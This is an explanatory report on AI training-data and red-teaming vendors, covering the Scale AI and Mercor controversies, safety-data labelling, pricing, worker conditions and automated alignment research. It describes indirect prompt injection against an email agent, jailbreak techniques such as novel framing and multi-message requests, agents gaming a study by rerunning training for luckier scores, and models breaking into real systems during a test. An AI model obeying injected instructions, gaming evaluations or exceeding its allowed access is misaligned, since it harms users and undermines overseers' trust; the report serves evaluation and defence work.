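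Large Chinese buyers have started to check data by ablation, which means training a model with and without one supplier's data and comparing the results. According to 虎嗅网, they test each supplier this way and permanently exclude those whose data does not help. Ablation works well for coding data, since a model that codes better scores higher on coding tests. It is less reliable for safety data, because a model may refuse more of the dangerous requests in a test and still be open to attacks that nobody thought to include. Red-team reports have no equivalent check, although a developer can plant a weakness in the system and see whether the testers find it.

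Contracts for labelled data seem easy to leave. Two sources told Reuters that Google could quickly move its work away from Scale AI because of how such contracts are structured, though Reuters did not give the notice periods. This lets customers drop a poor supplier, but it also makes it risky for a vendor to hire people before it has orders.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was planning to leave and talking to Scale's competitors, according to Reuters. Microsoft was also backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave. Scale declined to discuss Google, but said its business remained strong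 and it was committed to protecting customers' data.

Meta's investment was not the only reason for these departures. Google had been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year. OpenAI's finance chief first said the company would keep working with Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that, days later, a spokesperson confirmed OpenAI was ending the relationship. The spokesperson said OpenAI had started doing so before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. This is plausible, because sources had separately told Reuters that OpenAI decided to pull back months earlier. OpenAI also bought only a small fraction of its data from Scale. The evidence that the deal drove a customer away is therefore much stronger for Google than for OpenAI.

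Scale's customers had good reason to worry. They often gave it proprietary data and prototypes of unreleased products, so that its workers could label the results. Even without seeing a prototype, a vendor can learn a lot from an order:

- The subject suggests which abilities the developer is working on.
- A sudden rush may mean that a release is close.
- The instructions to workers show how the developer thinks a good answer differs from a bad one.
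- Repeated orders for the same kind of example suggest that the model keeps failing at something.

Safety orders can be especially revealing. If a developer urgently asks for thousands of examples of how to refuse questions about viruses, the vendor can guess that the next model is good at virology and that its safeguards are not yet ready. A competitor could use this to plan a launch, and an attacker to choose a target.

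Scale's competitors quickly said they were benefiting. The head of Handshake, which supplies experts with doctorates, said demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Turing, another data vendor, called neutrality "essential". Both were trying to attract customers, but they were probably right that customers wanted a vendor no rival owned.

A developer can split work among several vendors so that no single vendor sees all its plans. It can also compare their quality and prices, and keep working if one fails or a rival buys it. However, more companies then hold its secrets. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a leak each year, a developer with one vendor has a 5% chance of losing everything it shared. With five vendors, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 23%, but a typical leak exposes only a fifth of the material. Over many years, the developer would lose about the same amount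 of information either way, but in smaller pieces. This is often an improvement, because a fifth of a plan may be of little use to anyone. The 23% figure assumes that leaks at different vendors are unrelated, but vendors that use the same software may all have the same flaw.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, one of the vendors OpenAI turned to as it left Scale, suffered a breach in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. A hacking group called TeamPCP had added malicious code to LiteLLM to collect passwords and other credentials. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, the infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

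On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed the breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Mercor did not answer specific questions about that claim, and reports that the hackers had customers' datasets were unconfirmed at that point.

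In July, Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, gave more detail on the stolen material, which included contractors' social security numbers, passport scans and recorded interviews, as well as internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta sets up reinforcement learning. If that description is accurate, the criminals offering the material for sale had the kind of information that customers had feared Scale would give to Meta.

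Records of how a developer labels safety data could help an attacker. They may show where the developer draws the line between acceptable and dangerous requests, and so how to word a request that stays just within what is allowed. The records could also save a competitor time. According to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, specialised datasets from companies like Mercor are one large reason models kept improving after developers had collected most of the web.

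After the breach, Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but looked into whether the breach had exposed its training data, TechRepublic reported, citing WIRED. Foody told Lazarus in July that "every frontier lab has expanded their relationship with us since the data breach". This is hard to reconcile with 茄子's report two weeks later that Meta had still not resumed work, unless Foody was leaving Meta out.

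Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, double the figure at the start of the year. But demand for expert data was rising quickly, so customers may have bought more from Mercor without trusting it more. Lazarus suggested that developers might have no other vendor for work on this scale. If so, a developer's threat to leave after a breach is not very convincing, and vendors have less reason to spend money on security.

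Contractors had even less influence. They had to hand over identity documents to get work, and some of them will be harmed if criminals use those documents. In April, claimants filed a class action against Mercor in California. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring vendors to delete identity documents after checking them, so that another breach would expose fewer of them.

### Sales to Chinese developers

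American data vendors also sell to Chinese companies that compete with their American customers. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. *The $500M Side Door*, in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, relayed some of the details. According to Forbes, Chinese customers accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue and at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue at another vendor, AfterQuery. Surge AI's chief executive had travelled to China to meet developers. The Chinese company Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

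Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose their customers. None of the three denied the sales, which no American rule forbids. The New York Post later asked the three companies and Turing about the matter, but none responded (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

The $500 million figure is a rough estimate. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave it to Forbes and said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers all kinds of data labelling.

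ChinaTalk published its own investigation on 11 November, linking nine American vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, to work for Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. The most specific finding was that Mercor appeared to have sold Alibaba reinforcement learning environments for software engineering, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets feedback. ChinaTalk warned that similar environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses, but did not establish that any vendor had sold those to China.

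The dispute became more public in December, when Ali Ansari, the head of the rival vendor micro1, and the founders of Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The chief executive also denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The 1% and 2% figures may both be right if they cover different periods. At Mercor's June pace, 1% of its revenue would be $20 million a year and 2% would be $40 million. Mercor seems to want more of this business. Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as clients.

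Roko's Basilisk claims that vendors work out how to write good tasks and grading rules on custom projects for American developers, then use the same methods to make standard datasets for several buyers. Those buyers save months of trial and error. A vendor can do this without copying any files, so an ordinary confidentiality clause may not prevent it. This claim about reused methods is better supported than the claim that Mercor resold data it had made for OpenAI or Anthropic under a confidential contract. Such a resale would be a serious breach of trust, but none of these reports establishes that it happened.

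An American developer could pay a vendor not to work for certain competitors. This would be expensive, because the vendor would want compensation for the lost sales, and each developer would have to bargain separately. Scale gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its rivals were free to keep selling.

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants the government to use its buying power instead. He argues that vendors should not hold US government contracts while helping companies the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract, so such a rule could affect both. But a vendor might keep its Chinese customers if they bring in more money than the government does. The data consultant Sean Cai told Forbes that a broader ban on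 exports would damage American open-source developers, because only the two or three richest companies could afford to build their own networks of experts.

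## How safety data is made, priced and checked

Developers can pay vendors well under a dollar for a basic safety label or $100 for a single expert annotation. In both cases the developer depends on people applying its rules consistently, and it is easy to overestimate how well they do.

### Five kinds of safety data

The simplest safety data is harmful content with labels. Workers read passages or look at images and mark those that contain, for example, threats or sexual abuse. The developer trains a classifier on these examples, adjusting it whenever its answer differs from the label, until it can recognise similar new material. Developers also keep some labelled examples out of training to measure how often the finished classifier misses harmful material or flags harmless material. OpenAI bought labels like these in 2021 to make ChatGPT less toxic. A TIME investigation found that OpenAI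 borrowed the idea from social media companies such as Facebook, which already used AI to detect hate speech.

Attack prompts are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. The writer might present a forbidden question as a scene from a novel, or spread it over several messages. Developers test a model by running the prompts and counting how often it complies, and train it by pairing each prompt with a good refusal. A prompt used in training makes a poor test, because the model may have learned to refuse that particular wording while still complying with others. Developers also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", or the model may start refusing those too.

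Preference pairs are two answers to the same question, with a worker's choice of the better one. Surge AI's workers also explain their choices, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. The developer often uses the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. A common formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A:

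chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the workers' choices as closely as possible, and the developer then trains the main model to give answers that score highly. The workers' bad habits also carry over, so if they tend to pick the more flattering answer, the main model learns to flatter.

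Expert-written questions test whether a model knows something dangerous. A biologist might ask why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing. The best questions have answers that experts agree on but a quick search won't find. The developer gives the questions to a version of the model without safeguards and compares its score with human experts' scores to help judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The questions are expensive to replace, and if they leak into a later model's training data, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

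Scoring guides, or rubrics, list what a good answer should contain and avoid. For a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a guide might give three points for a clear warning about bleach and ammonia and two for saying what to do after breathing the fumes, and subtract five for advice on producing more gas. Another model can then mark thousands of answers against the guide. The developer can use the marks to compare models, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no equally objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, as ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains, so demand for scoring guides has grown. Much safety advice also lacks such a test.

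### One batch from policy to training

Suppose a developer orders labels for 10,000 chat messages to build a classifier that detects threats of violence. The order is hypothetical, but reporters have described several of the steps involved.

The developer's safety staff first write a policy that defines what counts as a threat. The policy might include only statements that a reasonable reader would take seriously, which would exclude "I'll kill my brother, he finished the milk." The vendor and developer then turn this definition into task instructions, with examples of difficult cases and a rule for what to do when unsure.

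Next, the vendor recruits workers. Surge recruits through a subsidiary called Data Annotation, which gives applicants tests that imitate the job. According to ifeng, Mercor asked a writer using the pseudonym Katya to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and scoring guides. Each task took hours, and reviewers checked the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. This secrecy protects the developer's plans but makes it harder for workers to judge cases that the instructions do not cover.

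Workers also need to understand the culture that the messages come from. In 2022, Surge relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and found that 30% of the original labels were severely wrong. Google had sent the posts to workers in India, who labelled a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's as love. Surge sells labels, so it had a commercial interest in finding errors, but mistakes like this are easy to recognise.

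In the labelling step, two workers mark each message without seeing each other's answers. The vendor mixes in hidden quizzes, which are messages whose correct labels it already knows. These have to include plenty of threats, because if only 10% are threats, a worker who marks everything harmless will score 90%.

If the two workers disagree on 1,000 messages, a senior reviewer decides those cases. Some disagreements will come from careless mistakes. Others will show that the policy is unclear, and the developer should then rewrite the instructions and have workers relabel the affected messages. Adding a third worker and taking a majority vote would settle the labels but leave the policy unclear.

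The developer then checks a sample before accepting the batch. If a tenth of the messages are threats, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 20, so one mistake among them changes the measured error rate for threats by five percentage points. Sampling the messages marked harmful separately from those marked harmless works better. After accepting the batch, the developer might use 8,000 messages to train the classifier, 1,000 to decide how strict to make it and 1,000 for a final test.

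### Pay and prices

Published pay rates rarely separate safety work from other AI training work, and their sources vary in quality. For the early work in Kenya, TIME saw contracts and pay stubs, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a union and campaign group's survey of 160 American data workers. Most of the other figures are advertised rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats some that Bloomberg found, and AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median across 49 platforms. The Mercor average comes from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, which gives no method for it.

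| Workers | Hourly pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyans labelling text for OpenAI | $1.32 to $2, take-home | 2021–22 | Popular Science |
| American data workers | $15, median | 2025 | Communications Workers of America |
| Data Annotation, general work | $25 to $50, advertised | August 2026 | Contrary Research |
| Data Annotation, specialists | $75 to $150, advertised | August 2026 | Contrary Research |
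| Mercor contractors | $110, average | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Software engineers | Up to $120, advertised | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170, advertised | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400, advertised | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| All listings with a stated rate | $50, median | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |

Rates also vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compared jobs open to Americans on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. The jobs under one heading may be quite different, but the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work.

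A high hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean a high income. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average. At $110 an hour, that would be about an hour and a quarter of work a day. The two figures come from different months, so this is a rough estimate, but most of these contractors probably can't treat the work as a full-time job.

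OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, the outsourcing company behind the Kenyan work, $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. Workers told TIME that they read 150 to 250 passages a day. If they worked eight hours, OpenAI paid roughly 40 to 67 cents per passage and the worker received 4 to 11 cents. Some of the difference would have gone to managers, offices and checking the work.

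At American rates, labeling each of the order's 10,000 messages twice takes about 333 hours if each label takes a minute, which costs $8,333 at $25 an hour. Reviewing the 1,000 disagreements adds $2,500 if each takes three minutes and reviewers earn $50 an hour. With a markup of about 50%, like Mercor's, the developer pays $16,250, or about $1.63 per message. Having a third worker label everything would add $6,250 to that price. A vendor that quotes a much lower price for the same work may be skipping some of the checks.

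Surge has no public price list and charges by the project. Contrary Research estimates that Surge charges between 1.5 and 10 times as much as its competitors. Paying more can make sense if bad labels would force a developer to retrain a model, but the developer has to be able to tell whether the labels are better.

### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Vendors and developers often judge labels by how often two workers agree. Suppose two labellers each mark 10% of messages as harmful and agree on 90% of them. For 1,000 messages, their answers must look like this:

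| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 50 | 50 |
| First labeller: harmless | 50 | 850 |

Two labellers agree on 900 messages, but 850 of those are messages both marked harmless. When the first labeller marks a message as harmful, the second agrees only half the time. A classifier trained on these labels would get very inconsistent examples of what counts as harmful.

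Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who each marked a random 10% of messages as harmful would both choose "harmless" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both choose "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would therefore agree on 82% of messages without reading any of them. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

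A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each labeller had marked half the messages as harmful, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Raw agreement becomes even less informative when harm is rarer. If two labellers each mark ten out of 1,000 messages as harmful, with no overlap, they agree on 98% of the messages but never agree that a message is harmful. Their work would still meet a contract's requirement of 95% agreement. Such a requirement also gives workers an incentive to mark everything harmless, because that is the quickest way to agree.

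When harmful messages are very rare, a few mistakes can lower kappa a lot, so the developer should also look at the four numbers in the table. One solution is to use an existing classifier to select suspicious messages, so that perhaps half the batch is harmful. This gives the labellers more practice with difficult cases, but the batch no longer resembles ordinary traffic. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two workers who misread sarcasm in the same way will agree perfectly even though both are wrong.

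### Working conditions

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama's workers in Kenya, according to TIME reporting quoted in *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023). The passages included descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Workers had access to counsellors but still reported lasting emotional harm, and one described the work as torture. Sama also started a pilot project to label images, some of them illegal in the United States. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. The contracts were worth $200,000, which would have paid for 16,000 hours at the agreed price if the work had run its full course.

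OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build its tool for detecting harmful content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). In November 2024, CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour* reported workers' complaints of low pay and inadequate mental health support. Sama replied that $2 an hour was a fair wage in Kenya, according to Condia. Appen, another data company, gives the same figure as its minimum base rate there. Kenyan workers accused it of asking for photos of children for a few cents. In a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Appen said it did not tolerate unfair treatment and consistently exceeded legal requirements. In these replies, the companies address whether the pay is normal for Kenya, but not whether it is enough for reading disturbing material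 all day.

The disputes continued in 2026. In March, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work for AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that some had formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions. Thirty former moderators of Meta's platforms are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million. One accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) counts more than 100 former workers seeking accountability. In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described continuing complaints in Nairobi that the job had damaged moderators' mental health. These moderators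 screened social media posts and did not label AI training data, but the exposure is similar, and a court ruling on who is responsible for outsourced workers could affect both kinds of work.

American workers earn more but have some of the same problems. In the union's survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Five unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective wage to about $12.80. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The survey is small and the union campaigns for these workers, so the exact percentages may not apply to the whole industry. A lawsuit against Surge in May 2025 alleged that the company wrongly classified its workers as contractors, which the plaintiffs' lawyers called "wage theft on a massive scale".

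Work can also stop without warning. Katya's first project at Mercor paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening. The training call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

Vendors also monitor their workers closely. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reported in October that the privacy group noyb was filing complaints about Outlier, a Scale AI platform with 900,000 workers. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, describes five complaints under European privacy law. The complaints allege that outside trackers follow workers on the job, that workers face repeated face and identity checks, and that four people who asked for their personal data got no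 answer. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it disclosed its practices and that they prevented fraud, protected clients' secrets and ensured correct payment. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

On some Outlier projects, software captures the worker's screen about once a minute, including any open private messages. Workers who refuse can't do paid work on that project. Outlier can suspend an account or withhold pay based on an automated system's findings, in severe cases after a single image. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks and about workers secretly using a chatbot to write their answers, but a false alarm could cost a worker a day's pay.

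Poor conditions can also lower the quality of the data. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with time targets felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. A hurried labeller is most likely to make mistakes on long or ambiguous messages, which are often the most useful for training a classifier.

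### How far AI can replace human labels

Developers can avoid some of these costs by having models produce the data. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. The model answers a provocative question, criticises its answer using one of the principles and writes a better version. The developer then trains the model on the improved answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the principles more closely, doing the job that workers do with preference pairs. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and AI supplied those for harmlessness.

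Anthropic's classifiers also learn from conversations that a language model writes to fit a list of rules. This spares workers from reading thousands of disturbing passages, and the developer can quickly generate new conversations if the rules change. But Anthropic still relied on people to attack the system to find weaknesses. AI-generated examples also tend to share the blind spots of the model that wrote them. Two copies of a model may get a very high kappa because they agree on nearly every label, yet make the same mistakes.

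AI agents can now do some of the research as well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks.

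Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The main score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 90% of cases gained 30 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 75%.

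The agents improved the models on all ten failures, including on a test they did not know about. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic.

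Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may have been luck. The difference in total cost is also smaller than the difference in hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, but five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers used for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

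The checks also let some possible side effects through. The models scored lower on following instructions after all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance, so the study did not disqualify these methods. The study also did not examine whether the improvements would last through long further training. A monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a luckier score, but none of these attempts became a winning method.

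In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After training on about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The two amounts of data cannot be compared directly, because the early Opus model had already had some safety training and Llama's comparisons were not aimed at the same ten problems. But the trial suggests that a developer with good tests may need to buy much less training data.

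The tests still depend on people. Chen and colleagues had someone inspect about 25 questions and 25 model answers before accepting each benchmark. They also found that training against a single benchmark did not improve results on others, so developers need several good tests for each failure. A new kind of failure may have no test yet, which leaves agents without a measure to optimize.

So far, AI-generated data does not seem to have reduced overall demand for human work. PYMNTS reported in October that data annotator was fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, and that experts now made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. Routine labelling is probably the easiest work to replace, since a model can apply a clear written rule very cheaply. A virologist who writes test questions is harder to replace, because a developer that lets a model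 write them still needs a virologist to check the answers.

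## What paid red teaming delivers

A developer that pays for red teaming gets a set of attacks that worked, with enough detail to repeat them, and a count of the attempts that failed. The successful attacks are usually more useful, because the developer can fix the weaknesses they expose. Failed attempts are weak evidence of safety unless there are a great many of them and the attackers were skilled.

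### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that reads a user's email and books travel. The developer fears that a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that make the agent forward private messages. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instructions in something the agent will read instead of giving them to it directly. The developer hires a vendor to find out how easily such attacks succeed. The example and its figures are invented, but vendors describe most of the steps.

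The developer and the vendor first define the harm. In *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, Irregular, a vendor that tests models' hacking abilities, recommends starting with the decision the test should inform, then choosing the abilities to measure, and then setting thresholds. Here the decision is whether the agent may send email without asking the user. The developer might allow this if fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

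The vendor then needs access, which for this test should be to the finished product with all its filters, since a real attacker would face those too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that even evaluators with access often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap.

Human testers might give the agent a false pretext, spread a request over several messages or plant instructions in an attachment. When an attack works, software can produce thousands of variations. Gray Swan uses a language model that it trained on strategies from its public contests and adapts to each customer's policies. People remain useful because they may notice odd behaviour that nobody told the software to look for.

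Suppose the vendor makes 4,000 attempts and 40 of them cause the agent to forward a message, an attack success rate of 1%. The vendor and the customer must have agreed what counts as a success, such as whether drafting the message without sending it is enough. Another model often marks the attempts first. If it wrongly counts 0.5% of the failures as successes, it will add about 20 false successes to the 40 real ones, so people should check every attempt it marks as a success. The vendor should also judge severity, because a leaked restaurant booking matters much less than a leaked password.

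After reading the report, the developer could train the model on the successful attacks, add a filter, or make the agent ask the user before writing to a new address. The last fix would probably be the most reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it would interrupt users more often. Filters have a similar drawback, as Fable 5's classifiers showed.

Finally, the vendor tests the agent again. Repeating the same 40 attacks would only show whether the developer had fixed those 40. A careful vendor could keep ten secret until the retest. If the agent resists the 30 the developer saw but falls for the other ten, the repair was too narrow. The vendor should also try new attacks, as well as some ordinary requests to check whether the agent now refuses to do its job.

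### Experts, contests and software

Alice, formerly ActiveFence, sells red teaming by expert teams. According to *Schwartz* (2026), the company spent eight years cataloguing some of the worst material on the internet, which gives its researchers many real examples of harmful behaviour to imitate. Before a release, they test the model with malicious prompts and simulated agent tasks. After a release, Alice looks for data leaks and policy breaches on behalf of businesses that have added their own policies to a developer's model. Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its customers, but its chief executive would not say which models it had tested, citing confidentiality, so outsiders can't connect its work to a particular release.

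Irregular also employs experts, but much of its work consists of building simulated computer networks for models to attack. In one scenario, a model helps a malicious employee steal from a company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one older model for comparison before a release. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to run them. These tests measure how much damage a model could do, while Alice's work before a release mostly tests whether the safeguards hold.

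Gray Swan's Arena is an open contest in which people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company launched a redesigned version on 20 October. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

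A contest can buy many attempts cheaply because most contestants win little or nothing. At $150 an hour, $300,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of expert work. If 1,000 contestants spent 20 hours each, the sponsors would get 20,000 hours for the same money, though many of those hours would come from beginners. Gray Swan puts the Arena's community at about 15,000 people based on membership of a chat channel, so the number of active members may be much smaller.

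Contests also attract people whom a vendor would not think to hire. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best contestants to join paid engagements. It keeps the most sensitive work off the public Arena, where everything has safeguards. In private arenas, vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack versions of models that have no safeguards.

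The third approach is software that customers run themselves, such as Promptfoo. A customer describes what its application should and should not do, and the program generates attacks, sends them and grades the replies. This suits a bank that has built a chatbot on someone else's model and wants to test it after every change. It is less suited to finding dangers the bank has not thought of, and outsiders have little reason to trust the results because the bank runs and grades the tests itself.

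| Approach | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Alice, Irregular | Sensitive or specialised dangers | Few experts, and mostly confidential results |
| Open contest | Gray Swan's Arena | Finding a wide variety of attacks | Unsuitable for secret models or dangerous knowledge |
| Software tool | Promptfoo | Frequent retests of an application | May miss new kinds of attack |

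A developer can combine all three by having experts look for new weaknesses, using a contest to widen the search, and then running the successful attacks automatically against every later version.

### What system cards reveal

Developers publish some of the results in system cards. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in its cards for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE scoring framework to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4. Gray Swan advertises that it has more such citations than any other red-teaming partner. These citations show that developers used a vendor's work, but not that they changed anything as a result.

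Outside testing can affect a release without leading to a repair, as when Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. It can also improve the developer's own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Repeating this would have taken a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. The assessors spent several weeks on the review and gave structured recommendations. A developer can't recall models like these, so a mistake in the test could do as much harm as a weakness in the safeguards.

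One of the best-documented changes came from a paid test that went wrong. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during a faulty hacking exercise. In September 2026, the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it how recklessly the models might behave in such an exercise. After the break-ins, it added one to its own tests.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the developer repairs its email agent, and the vendor makes 300 new attempts without a success. The true success rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each attempt would fail with probability 0.99, and all 300 would fail with probability

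0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

A success rate above 1% would make 300 straight failures even less likely, so the result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately (3 ÷ 300 = 1%).

An attacker who can keep trying may not mind a 1% success rate. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

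1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The next table shows the highest success rate that is still plausible after different numbers of failed attacks with no successes, and what that rate would mean for an attacker who tries 100 times.

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
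| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The developer wanted to show that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would work, which required about 3,000 attempts without a success, ten times as many as it bought.

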